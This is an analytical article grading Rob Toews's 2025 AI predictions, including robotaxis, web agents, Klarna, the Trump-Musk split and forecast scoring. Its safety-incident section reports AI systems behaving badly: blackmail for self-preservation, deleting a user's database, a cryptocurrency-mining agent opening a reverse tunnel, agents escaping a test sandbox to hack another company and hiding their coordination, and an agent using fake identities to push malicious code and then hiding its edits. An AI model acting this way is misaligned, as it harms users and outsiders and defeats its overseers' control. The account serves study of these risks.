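# Rob Toews's AI predictions for 2025 and how they fared

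## The ten predictions and how Toews graded them

In December 2024 Rob Toews, a partner at the venture capital firm Radical Ventures, published ten predictions about artificial intelligence in 2025 in his Forbes column. He publishes such a list every December and grades it a year later. He graded five of the 2025 predictions right and five wrong. Toews runs Radical's Bay Area office. According to Radical Ventures' *Rob Toews*, before becoming an investor he worked on autonomous-vehicle policy in the Obama White House and then helped lead the strategy team at Zoox, a self-driving car startup that Amazon later bought.

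Radical Ventures posted excerpts from the predictions when they came out. A year later, Toews (2025) gave a verdict and a reason for each in *Grading Our 2025 AI Predictions*. Llama is Meta's family of language models, which other people can download and run. A scaling law is a measured pattern in which a model's error falls predictably as data, model size or computing power grows. A web agent is a program that operates websites on someone's behalf. Toews uses "AI safety incident" to mean an event in which an AI system itself acts against human intentions and outside human control, not one in which people misuse AI.

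| No. | Prediction | Verdict | Toews's main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Meta will begin charging for use of Llama | Wrong | Meta will probably seek revenue from its best models, but has not done so yet |
| 2 | Researchers will find and exploit scaling laws beyond text, above all in robotics and biology | Right | New results from robotics, self-driving and protein-design companies |
| 3 | Donald Trump and Elon Musk will fall out messily, with meaningful consequences for AI | Right | The public break of June 2025, plus policy effects that he infers |
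| 4 | Web agents will go mainstream as consumer AI's next killer application | Wrong | The products do not work reliably enough for everyday use |
| 5 | Multiple serious efforts to put AI data centres in space will take shape | Right | SpaceX, Blue Origin, Google and several startups took up the idea |
| 6 | An AI system will pass the "Turing test for speech" | Wrong | Lag, clumsy turn-taking and over-polished delivery still give voice models away |
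| 7 | Major progress on AI systems that can themselves build better AI systems | Right | AI-written papers got through blind review; OpenAI and new startups adopted the goal |
| 8 | OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading labs will shift their focus to applications | Right | Coding products, industry tools and ChatGPT's revenue |
| 9 | Robotaxis will win a double-digit share of ride-hailing in at least five major US cities | Wrong | They managed it in three |
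| 10 | The first real AI safety incident will occur | Wrong | No public report of an AI system pursuing its own goals against its users |

The five predictions Toews marked right mostly forecast a direction or a degree, such as "major progress", "serious efforts", or labs "increasingly shifting" their focus. Most of the five he marked wrong named something that either happens or doesn't, such as a fee, a pass in a test, or a number of cities. The "right" grades may all be fair, but the wording made them easier to give, because someone grading his own list can nearly always find major progress somewhere in a year of AI.

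### The five lesser calls

Web agents improved in 2025. OpenAI launched Operator, Anthropic launched Claude for Chrome, and both OpenAI and Perplexity released browsers with built-in agents. Toews still marked his prediction wrong, because hardly anyone used these products regularly and they failed too often. Web agents have since become much more reliable. Yutori, a startup that builds them, reports that its model scores 97.3% on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of web tasks, compared with 61.3% for Operator. Whether web agents are now a "killer app" depends on how regularly people use them, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

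Toews said his space prediction drew more scepticism and derision from readers than any other. A year later, he could point to Elon Musk's SpaceX, Jeff Bezos's Blue Origin and Google's Project Suncatcher, a plan to put the company's AI chips in orbit. He had predicted only that efforts would "take shape", so announcements were enough to meet the forecast. Google planned to launch its first chips in 2027 at the earliest, and as of late 2026 that date is still ahead. One of Toews's arguments for the idea was weaker than the forecast. He wrote that space is so cold that heat from the chips would "immediately and harmlessly dissipate", but a vacuum has no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite has to radiate it from large panels.

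The "Turing test for speech" adapts Alan Turing's proposal that a machine passes if people conversing with it can't tell it from a human. Toews invited readers to talk to ChatGPT and hear the difference, which is reasonable but is not a test. The excerpts from his forecast list skills a system would need, such as near-zero lag, smooth handling of interruptions and recognizing sarcasm, but don't specify judges, a conversation length or a pass mark. Without those criteria, it is still unclear in late 2026 whether voice models pass, though they have had another year to improve.

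As a milestone for AI that builds better AI, Toews had predicted that a top conference would accept a paper written entirely by an AI agent. This more or less happened. Workshops at the International Conference on Learning Representations accepted papers by systems from the startups Sakana and Autoscience, and the Association for Computational Linguistics accepted one from Intology into its main proceedings. Writing a paper is not the same as building a better AI system, and Toews conceded in December 2025 that nobody had yet got self-improvement to work. Events since then have tended to support this verdict. By late 2026 AI was doing a growing share of the research at the leading labs, and OpenAI had set 2026 as the date for a first working version of its "AI researcher".

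Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are good evidence that the labs moved into applications. Both have lasted, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs. Toews's other main example, ChatGPT, is an odd choice. He cites it as the chief driver of OpenAI's growth from 6 to 20 billion dollars in annualised revenue during 2025, but it dates from 2022, so its success is little evidence of a *shift* in 2025. He also mentioned a hiring platform that OpenAI planned to launch in 2026 and rumoured products for lawyers and customer support, but reserved judgement on them.

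### The ninth prediction: robotaxis or Klarna

The robotaxi verdict is the only one of the ten based on a count. Toews used figures from YipitData, a firm that sells market estimates, for the share of ride-hailing held by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi service, in October 2025.

| City | Waymo | Uber |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 24% | 54% |
| Phoenix | 16% | 52% |
| Los Angeles | 13% | 56% |
| Austin | 8% | 64% |
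| Atlanta | 6% | 59% |

Zoox, Toews's former employer, was running robotaxis in Las Vegas but had no meaningful market share there. That left three cities, and his prediction required five. He wrote "Almost!" and marked the prediction wrong.

He expected these shares to keep climbing in 2026. Waymo did expand, and *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported that it was open to the public in 14 cities by September 2026. But YipitData estimated its San Francisco share at 15% in June 2026, below the 24% Toews had given eight months earlier and the 27% that *Waymo leads autonomous taxi race in the US* (The Star, 2025) gave for the middle of 2025. YipitData's June 2026 estimates for Los Angeles and Phoenix were 15% and 16%. These figures come from *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a Russian trade-press item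 that relays them from Business Insider.

Waymo almost certainly did not lose a third of its San Francisco business. Using data from the California regulator, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) counts 1.53 million driverless rides in the state in September 2026, up 50% from a year earlier. The drop in Waymo's estimated share more likely comes from a change in the area measured. Waymo kept enlarging its service zones, and Darth Sahara warns that the territory over which YipitData calculates the share changed with them. The June 2026 estimates also measure the value of bookings, while Toews doesn't say what his measure. "Market share in San Francisco" is therefore not one stable number, which is a problem for a forecast that depends on it. The area could change again, because Waymo's regulatory filings in California now cover 18 counties,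 up from five.

The June 2026 estimates cover the same three cities that passed in 2025, all still in double digits, so the count stays at three. Growth has also been uneven. Hubbard finds that Waymo's California rides fell 3% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, and that its cars drove 47.9% of their miles without a passenger.

The ninth prediction differs between the excerpts that Radical Ventures posted in December 2024 and the list Toews graded. In the excerpts, it concerns Klarna, a Swedish payments company that was preparing to sell shares to the public. Toews predicts that the company's claims about its use of AI will "come under scrutiny and prove ...". The graded list has a prediction about robotaxis instead and doesn't mention Klarna. The other nine predictions match in order and almost word for word, and neither Radical nor Toews explains the change in either post.

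On the face of it, Toews's Klarna prediction would have done well, since the scrutiny came when he expected it. Klarna had boasted in 2024 that its chatbot did the work of 700 human agents, and its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said in February 2025 that AI could already do every job humans do. In May he told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had produced "lower quality", and that Klarna was recruiting people so that customers could always reach a human. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) also quotes an outside engineer, Gergely Orosz, who had tried the bot and found that it recited documentation and passed him on to a person.

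The headlines overstated the reversal, though. Ivanova reports that the new hiring amounted to two freelance agents and a pilot scheme, and that Klarna still wasn't replacing employees who left. A week later Siemiatkowski denied any retreat. He told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Klarna CEO*, that the chatbot was handling 1.3 million errands a month, the work of about 800 people, which was more than the original claim. Klarna also said that the bot handled two-thirds of customer-service chats and resolved them in two minutes on average, compared with eleven for human agents, and that customers were equally satisfied with both. All of these numbers are Klarna's own. Siemiatkowski did admit that he tends to promise in three months what will probably take three years.

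The grade for the ninth prediction, about Klarna, depends on which of the company's claims one tests. "AI can do all jobs" was a wild overstatement, and Klarna's own hiring is evidence against it. The more specific claim about 700 agents did not collapse in the same way. Toews failed his robotaxi prediction because robotaxis reached three cities instead of five. By that standard, the Klarna prediction should probably fail too, since "wildly" is a high bar and the evidence supports something closer to "prematurely". A more forgiving grader would pass it, so the score for the year is five or six out of ten.

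### What five out of ten can show

By Toews's own reading, five of his ten predictions came true. Because he attached no probabilities, the score doesn't show whether he knew how likely each one was. Five out of ten is what he should have expected if he privately thought every call was a toss-up, but it is a poor result if he was nearly certain of all ten.

The usual way to tell these cases apart is the Brier score. Take the probability the forecaster stated, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, square the gap, and average over all the forecasts. Zero is perfect and 1 is as bad as possible. If Toews had put 50% on everything, each gap would be 0.5 whatever happened, each square 0.25, and his score 0.25. With 90% on everything, the five hits would contribute 0.1² = 0.01 each and the five misses 0.9² = 0.81 each:

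(5 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.41

A confident forecaster who got five of ten right therefore does much worse than someone who gave every prediction a 50% chance. If a forecaster gives all ten the same probability p, the score is 0.25 + (p − 0.5)², which is best at p = 0.5. A forecaster can only do better by distinguishing the likelier predictions from the less likely ones. Had Toews put 80% on the five that came true and 40% on the five that didn't, he would have scored 0.10. The list he published is compatible with all three sets of probabilities.

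Ten predictions are also too few to measure a forecaster's accuracy precisely. If the predictions are independent, a score of five out of ten is statistically consistent with a true success rate anywhere from roughly 19% to 81%. Radical Ventures reports that Toews got six out of ten for 2024, but a one-point drop is too small to show that his forecasting got worse. One of those six was that companies would "meaningfully" adopt alternatives to the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, and "meaningfully" is vague enough to give a self-grader a lot of discretion.

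The annual State of AI Report (2026) also grades its own forecasts, but uses three marks. Of the forecasts it made from 2018 to 2025, 69 have come due, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. That is 48% counting only full hits, or 57% if a partial earns half a point. Toews's 11 out of 20 over two years falls between the two. These scores don't show that the two are equally good at forecasting, since each picked its own questions. Nor is 50% a natural pass mark. Many of the State of AI forecasts concern unlikely events, such as a particular acquisition collapsing within twelve months, and anyone could get a higher hit rate by predicting that nothing unusual will happen. Toews's own predictions also vary in difficulty. Being right about data centres in space, when readers laughed at the idea, deserves more credit than being right that AI labs would build more applications.

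Allowing a "partial" grade can change a forecaster's score considerably. Of the State of AI team's ten most recent graded forecasts, two were hits, three were misses and five were partials, so the team scored 20% if partials get no credit and 45% if they get half. Toews doesn't use a partial grade. His robotaxi prediction would move up to partial under the team's definition, which includes cases where events approached a threshold but didn't cross it. Some of the predictions he graded "right" might move down to partial. The Trump-Musk prediction, for example, combines several claims and is true only if all of them are.

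State of AI attributes its misses more to bad timing than to a wrong direction, and Toews similarly treats all five of his misses as early. He writes that web agents will perhaps break out in 2026, that the robotaxi shares will rise, and that a safety incident "will happen eventually". He deserves credit for still marking all five wrong, because almost any forecast can be defended by saying it will eventually come true.

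### Toews's investments

Toews invests in some of the fields he makes predictions about. A third-party profile, *Rob Toews*, lists him as a board director at Nabla Bio, Muon Space, Emerald AI and Yutori, among others. Radical's pages confirm that the firm has invested in all four, and each company's work relates to one of his predictions.

Yutori is the clearest case. In March 2025, three months after Toews predicted that web agents would go mainstream, its founders, Das, Parikh and Batra, announced in *Reimagining how we interact with the Internet* that Radical was the lead investor. Toews soon praised the team to Fortune as the lead investor, as Goldman (2025) reported in *Ex-Meta AI leaders debut an agent that scours the web for you*. In his grades, he calls Yutori "buzzy" but doesn't mention the stake. However, he marked the web-agent prediction wrong, which an investor promoting his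 own company would be unlikely to do.

Nabla Bio, which designs antibodies with AI, deserves more attention because Toews uses it as evidence. Radical Ventures' *Nabla Bio* dates the firm's investment to 2023, before the forecast, and the firm led the company's Series A funding round. Nabla is one of two biology examples Toews gives when he marks the scaling-law prediction right, and he again doesn't mention the stake. His verdict doesn't depend on Nabla alone, since he also cites the robotics company Generalist AI, Waymo and the protein-design startup Profluent, but readers should still know about the stake.

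Radical made two investments related to the space prediction. It led the Series A of Muon Space, as Radical Ventures' *Taking the High Ground* confirms. Muon builds and operates satellite constellations, so it stands to gain from general enthusiasm for hardware in orbit, though Toews doesn't cite it in his grades. Radical also incubated Emerald AI and led its funding. Emerald, by contrast, makes software that lets data centres on the ground use less power when the grid is under strain. Toews writes in *Reimagining Data Centers as Energy Assets* that the software cut a 256-chip cluster's power consumption by 25% for three hours in a field test in Phoenix. If Emerald succeeds, the power shortage that was Toews's main argument for going to space would become less pressing.

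Radical has also held a stake in the self-driving company Waabi since 2021, according to Radical Ventures' *Waabi*. Waabi worked on trucks until January 2026, when it agreed to put at least 25,000 robotaxis on Uber's platform and raised 750 million dollars from investors that, Fortune (2026) reports, again included Radical. Toews had marked his robotaxi prediction wrong a month earlier.

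## What counts as a first real AI safety incident

Toews marked his tenth prediction wrong because he knew of no AI system that had acted on its own goals against its users in 2025. Whether he graded it correctly depends on his definition of "AI safety", which he wrote in December 2024 and repeated a year later. The definition covers only the risk that AI systems behave in "misaligned ways that are outside of human control", and excludes other problems that AI causes, such as surveillance and bias. A system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers or users intend.

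In the excerpts that Radical Ventures posted, Toews predicted that the incident would probably harm nobody, that people would detect and neutralise it early, and that it would be "an eye-opening moment" for AI researchers and for society. For example, a model might secretly copy itself to another server to preserve itself, which researchers call self-exfiltration. Or it might sandbag, which means deliberately doing badly on a test of its abilities, to escape stricter scrutiny.

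Toews's definition requires only misaligned behaviour outside human control. He hedged the absence of harm with "most likely" and the early detection with "we expect", so a harmful incident would still count. He said without hedging that the incident would be eye-opening, but the headline predicts only that one will occur. An incident that hardly anyone heard about would therefore fulfil the headline prediction, even though it wouldn't match his description.

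Besides misuse, the definition excludes ordinary malfunction, in which the system tries but fails to follow its instructions. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes an apparent case involving Antigravity, Google's coding tool. A user asked it to clear a cache, and it deleted everything on the user's D: drive, including years of photographs.

Toews doesn't say whether a model's misbehavior counts if researchers staged the situation to test for it. The word "real" suggests that it doesn't. So does the timing, because experiments published before his forecast had already shown models scoring worse when a high score would have made their deployment less likely. If such results counted, the first incident would have come before the prediction.

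### Two tensions in the forecast

Toews's 2024 forecast contained two standards for a safety incident. In his sandbagging example, a model hides its abilities to advance "whatever goals it has been given", but his definition described a system deceiving people "in pursuit of its own goals". When he graded the prediction a year later, he applied the stricter standard, looking for a system "formulating and acting on its own goals" in conflict with its users' intentions. A model that lies to complete an assigned task fits the sandbagging example but probably fails the stricter standard.

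The choice between the two readings decides most of the cases below. A system with an assigned goal usually has to take intermediate steps that nobody specified, such as gaining access to something or avoiding interruption. Safety researchers have long worried about these steps, which a system can take without inventing its own goals. Toews's self-copying example fits this pattern, since a deleted model can't finish its task. The looser reading therefore seems closer to his concern.

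Sandbagging can only happen in a test, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues give as the reason they found none in ordinary use of AI. This creates a different problem for the forecast, because test results apparently did not count. The forecast makes sense if "real" excludes tests built to provoke misbehaviour but includes evaluations that measure something else, such as skill at chemistry or hacking. A model that sandbagged one of these evaluations unprompted would have done something real, because its developer would then base a release decision on a false score.

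### Four cases from 2025

| Case | Against its users' intentions? | Pursuing its own goals? | Outside a staged test? | Caught before serious damage? | Eye-opening? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 blackmail test | Yes | Possibly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Replit database deletion | Yes | No sign of it | Yes | No | Partly |
| Hacking campaign run with Claude | No | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| ROME cryptocurrency mining | Yes | Possibly | Yes | Mostly | Not in 2025 |

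When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported a test in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. Planted emails revealed that the company was about to replace the model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to expose the affair. This is manipulation for self-preservation, almost exactly what Toews had described, but Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model little choice besides blackmail and accepting its replacement. Critics object that such experiments can show what a model is capable of without showing what it tends to do. The test doesn't meet the "real" criterion, and Toews was right not to count it.

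Replit sells an AI agent that writes and runs software. In July 2025, the agent deleted a customer's production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. The agent clearly violated its user's intentions in a real deployment, and the public attention forced Replit to update it. But nothing about the deletion suggests that it served an aim of the agent's, since a system that is bad at following instructions would do the same thing. This is the closest of the four cases to plain malfunction.

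The third case is the one Toews discussed. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude, acting with a good deal of autonomy, to hack into organisations. According to Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the hackers got past Claude's safeguards by having it break the campaign into harmless-looking pieces, which they then passed to other instances of Claude. Toews excluded the case because people chose the goals and directed the operation. Claude acted against Anthropic's intentions, so a definition that considers developers' intentions as well as users' could include it. But that definition would make every successful jailbreak a safety incident and erase the line between misalignment and misuse, so Toews's exclusion is sound.

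ROME is the hardest case for his verdict. A team at Alibaba trained this agent with reinforcement learning, a method in which a model tries actions and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. According to *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's technical report, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations coming from the training servers early one morning. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside intruder. When the violations recurred, the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records and found that the violations coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code.

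The agent had used the team's graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency. It had also opened a reverse SSH tunnel, which lets a computer outside the network get in. Because the connection starts from the inside, a firewall that blocks only incoming traffic doesn't stop it. Neither action was requested in any prompt or needed for the agent's tasks.

ROME fits the 2024 description well. It acted against its developers' intentions and outside the limits they had set. Nobody had staged the situation, and a firewall caught the activity before it did much harm beyond wasting computing power. It is less clear whether the agent had its own goals. Mining didn't help with the assigned tasks, so overeagerness to complete them is a poor explanation. But trial-and-error training can produce strange behaviour with no stable aim behind it, and the team calls the events "instrumental side effects". The team's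 account doesn't give the number of episodes or quote the agent's reasoning.

The first version of the report, from December 2025, already contains all this, so the events took place within the year of the forecast. Toews graded his predictions in the middle of that month and allowed for incidents that nobody had publicly reported. The report covers the events in only a few paragraphs of a subsection on training data, so he can hardly be blamed for missing them, and ROME raised little awareness in 2025.

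ROME also fits poorly into the usual categories for such events. The warning scale in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* puts signs seen only in research at level 1 and isolated incidents in production at level 2. ROME falls between the two because it was still in training but reached a real network. The OECD's incident monitor sorts by harm instead. Its entry *OpenAI and Apollo Research Warn of Deceptive Behaviors in Advanced AI Models* (2025) classifies deceptive behaviour reported from experiments as a "hazard", partly because nobody had reported actual harm. Toews's forecast doesn't require harm, so the OECD's categories can't determine how to grade it.

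### Looking for scheming on X

Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London searched for cases of scheming that news reports miss. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and they looked for it in screenshots and shared chat links that people posted on X between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026.

The search gathered about 3.4 million posts that mentioned AI together with a word suggesting misbehaviour or alarm. A cheap language model, instructed to keep borderline posts, discarded about 95% of them, leaving 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the evidence in each remaining post from 0 to 9. Only 895 reached the threshold of 5. Merging posts about the same event left 698 "scheming-related incidents".

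An incident counts as "scheming-related" if it shows either misalignment or covertness, whereas scheming requires both. One agent on the list bulk-deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails while ignoring repeated commands to stop, which is alarming but not covert. The threshold score of 5 is also modest. A post can reach it if misbehaviour is a likelier explanation than ordinary error, even when the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or the post's credibility is in some doubt. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, one scored 8 and none scored 9. The team found nothing catastrophic and concedes that incompetence could explain many of the more damaging incidents.

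To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts by hand. Claude's scores agreed with their consensus slightly better than the experts agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). This shows that the scoring is consistent with expert judgement, but not that the screenshots are genuine or that users described events correctly.

Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, so more talk about scheming doesn't explain the whole increase. More use of agents might, because several popular ones came out during those five months, and the data don't include the number of interactions that went well. The growth also didn't continue at that pace. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) cites a later count of just over 300 for July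 2026. At the 47% monthly growth the team had estimated, there would have been well over a thousand incidents that month, although the counting method may have changed in between.

The team also missed some duplicates. It lists five Replit posts as five incidents, but two of them report the database deletion, which happened in July, before the study period began. Two more describe a single wiped codebase, and the fifth is a round-up of several companies' mishaps.

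October to December 2025 are the relevant months for Toews's forecast. The team reports 65 incidents from 12 October to 12 November but gives no separate count for the rest of the year. If the 698 incidents followed the team's estimated growth curve, roughly 200 of them occurred before the end of December.

At least one of these looks like actual scheming. Google's Gemini mentioned a user's experience with a tool called Alembic, which it had taken from stored personal data. When the user asked how it knew, it wrote out a plan in its reasoning to hide the source, then claimed to have made a logical guess. The X post about this dates from November 2025, judging by its ID number. The evidence is a screenshot of the model's reasoning, which the team warns may not reflect how a model reached its answer. The incident fulfills the prediction if any deception of a user is enough, but Toews plainly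 had something larger in mind.

### Whether 2026 met the prediction

Two incidents in July 2026 came much closer. In the first, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability on a benchmark called ExploitGym. The models had no direct internet access and could only install software packages through an internal server. According to OpenAI (2026), they found a previously unknown flaw in that server and moved through the company's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then inferred that Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to the test. They broke in using stolen credentials and other previously unknown flaws, and took the solutions from its production database.

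The models also communicated with one another without permission. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reported that OpenAI researchers later said the models had used the package server as a message board to share exploits and assign work. After OpenAI rebuilt the system and deleted the board, the models set up another.

In the second incident, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running another hacking evaluation. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst sequence, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone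 challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

This closely resembles the incident Toews described in 2024. The agent deceived someone to advance its assigned goal, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone. AISI contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it, but the agents had been carrying it out since 25 July. AISI had designed the evaluation to measure hacking skill, not to elicit deception.

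The set-up still weakens the case. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled the developers' safeguards against hacking, and it hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task without going outside the intended scope. But Mythos 5 also went outside that scope in runs where it had the instructions it needed.

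A stronger defence would be that the agent believed the maintainer was part of the simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the scenario. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Mistaken belief therefore explains only part of its behaviour.

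That defence works better for four earlier incidents that Anthropic found in its own testing. In those incidents, the evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, reported the July break-in at Hugging Face for the German broadcaster DW the day after OpenAI disclosed it. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, called it the first publicly known case of models escaping a test environment and hacking another company. The break-in also prompted a bipartisan US bill for an AI "kill switch", according to TechSpot.

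### The case for "Wrong" and the case against it

The best argument for Toews's grade is that none of the 2025 cases known to him combined a real setting with a goal that people hadn't set. The blackmail happened in a fictional company, the Replit agent may have just made a mistake, and the hackers directed Claude. Counting any of these as a hit would have stretched the forecast, and Toews refused to do that with his own prediction.

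The strict wording also has outside support. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American of the July 2026 incidents: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks talk of AI "going rogue" hides the decisions of the people who set up the tests. Anderson notes that OpenAI's agents pursued only the narrow goal of getting the test answers. If an incident requires a system with an agenda of its own, there may not have been one even in 2026.

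The best argument against the grade is that this requirement leaves out much of what makes such systems dangerous. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, points out in the same article that agents repeatedly chose routes their operators had not authorised when these looked useful. The maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to trick was in just as much danger even though the agent was pursuing someone else's goal. Toews's 2024 example allowed for assigned goals, and if those count, the AISI incident matches his description in almost every detail, though it came seven months late.

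ROME could mean that the first real incident happened in 2025. It acted outside its limits that year, without instructions and without a staged test, and Toews had predicted only that an incident would occur. "Wrong" was a fair grade given what he could have known in mid-December 2025. Given ROME and the looser reading of "goals", the event he predicted probably did happen that year, but the public alarm he expected from it came only in July 2026.

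## The Trump-Musk falling-out and its effect on AI policy

Toews's third prediction was that Donald Trump and Elon Musk would have a "messy falling-out" in 2025 and that this would have "meaningful consequences" for AI. Whether they fell out is easy to check, but the effect on AI is harder to judge because federal AI policy was going to change in 2025 whether or not the two men stayed friends.

When Toews wrote this, Musk had just become Trump's biggest donor and was about to run the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the new administration's cost-cutting office. Musk also owned xAI, a competitor of OpenAI, which he had co-founded and was now suing. In the excerpts that Radical Ventures posted, Toews gave two reasons to expect a break. The first was that Trump's allies rarely last, and Toews listed several from the first term, including Jeff Sessions, Rex Tillerson and John Bolton.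 The second was that both men are volatile and "burn people out".

Toews expected the break to be good for OpenAI and bad for Tesla's shareholders. He also thought it would disappoint people worried about AI safety, because it would "all but ensure" that the federal government took a hands-off approach to regulating AI.

### The break and the reconciliation

Musk left the government on apparently good terms, although he had already criticised Trump's main spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill, for increasing the deficit. He confirmed his departure on 28 May 2025, and two days later Trump gave him a warm send-off and said Musk was "really not leaving", according to the timeline in Axios' *How Trump and Musk went from bromance to bitter dispute* (2025). On 3 June, Musk called the bill a "disgusting abomination".

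Trump and Musk fell out publicly on 5 June. Trump told reporters he didn't know whether he and Musk would still have a great relationship, and Musk replied that Trump would have lost the election without him. Musk then called for Trump's impeachment, suggested a new political party, and claimed that the government's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein implicated Trump. KQED's *Trump Threatens to Cut Musk Contracts as Feud Quickly Escalates* noted that Musk gave no evidence for the Epstein claim. Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies.

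That settles the first claim, though it wasn't a bold one. Fortune's *The rise and fall of the Elon Musk-Donald Trump partnership* (2025) called the split "perhaps the most widely predicted break-up in American political history". People in Washington had expected from the start that the friendship would fail, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump-Musk Alliance Unravels Over ‘Big Beautiful Bill’* (2025).

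The break didn't last either. Musk apologised six days later, and the two fell out again about three weeks after that, according to The Independent. Trump then said he would "take a look" at deporting Musk. On 21 September they shook hands and talked at a memorial service for the activist Charlie Kirk, and the White House shared pictures of the reunion. By the time Toews graded the prediction, they had been on good terms again for about three months, which he doesn't mention. The reconciliation doesn't make him wrong, because he had predicted only that the relationship would sour before the end of the year, but it matters for his second claim, which depends on how long Musk was out of favour.

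By late 2026 Trump and Musk were allies again, with some friction. In October Trump gave the National Medal of Science to Musk, Google co-founder Sergey Brin, and the heads of the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD (PBS News, *Trump awards Elon Musk the National Medal of Science*, 2026). Musk acknowledged spending about $500 million on the 2026 midterm elections, according to *Trump respondió a Elon Musk por su distanciamiento de MAGA y advirtió* (Rivera, 2026). Democrats won Congress anyway, and in November Musk said that he felt "pretty foolish" about the money and was "not MAGA", meaning not part of Trump's political movement. Trump responded that Musk was "a friend of mine". Musk had reportedly travelled to China with Trump that week, according to *Trump backs Elon Musk in latest MAGA breakup* (Scribner, 2026).

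### AI policy before and after the break

Some of the policies that look like consequences of the break came before it.

| Date | Event | Could the break have caused it? |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Trump revokes Joe Biden's executive order on AI | No |
| January 2025 | Trump announces Stargate, a data-centre venture led by OpenAI and the investor SoftBank | No |
| May 2025 | The House passes the spending bill, including a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | No |
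| **5 June 2025** | **Trump and Musk break publicly** | |
| June–July 2025 | The Pentagon awards AI contracts worth up to 200 million dollars each to OpenAI, xAI, Google and Anthropic | Unlikely |
| July 2025 | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan | Perhaps some of its contents |
| December 2025 | Trump signs an order against state AI laws | Possibly, but the policy is older |

The hands-off approach was therefore in place while Musk was still in favour. Trump had ordered the AI Action Plan in January, with a July deadline, so the administration would have produced a plan even without the break in June. The December order pursued the same aim as the moratorium, which the Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July to strip from the spending bill. At most, the break could have changed what these documents contained or how hard the administration pushed them.

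The military contracts are weak evidence for an effect on OpenAI. OpenAI got its contract less than two weeks after the break, which left very little time for a change of favour to affect federal procurement. Musk's company got one with the same ceiling in July, during the second round of the quarrel. The contracts don't show that Trump was punishing Musk or rewarding his rival.

Tesla's shareholders did suffer, but briefly. On 5 June the share price fell about 14%, from roughly $332 to $285. *What did Musk get from Trump?* (thatnoisytrump.com, 2026), citing The Guardian, puts the loss in market value at about $152 billion. Over 2025, however, the price rose about 11%, from roughly $404 to $450, and it ended the year about 35% above its level just before the break. The shares had fallen further in the first quarter, losing more than a third of their value while Musk was working for Trump.

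Toews doesn't mention Tesla when he grades the prediction, which is odd because the one-day fall in its share price is the consequence most clearly linked to the break. Still, it is hard to call a temporary loss for one carmaker's investors a meaningful consequence for AI.

### The December 2025 order

As evidence of a hands-off policy, Toews writes that Trump had just issued an order that "bans states from implementing any AI regulations at all". This is wrong. The text of the order, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), doesn't ban or cancel a single state law. Instead, Trump directs federal agencies to put pressure on states in several ways:

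- The attorney general must set up a task force within 30 days to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The commerce secretary must publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days. States with laws on the list lose access to part of their remaining federal broadband money, as far as federal law allows.
- Agencies must consider making other grants conditional on states not passing such laws, or agreeing not to enforce them while they receive the money.
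- Two federal regulators must look at whether existing or new federal rules could override some state laws.
- White House advisers must draft a bill for Congress that would override conflicting state laws.

Trump tells the advisers drafting the bill not to propose overriding otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, most aspects of data-centre infrastructure, or how state governments buy and use AI. States could keep passing and enforcing AI laws after the order, but they would risk a lawsuit or a loss of funding.

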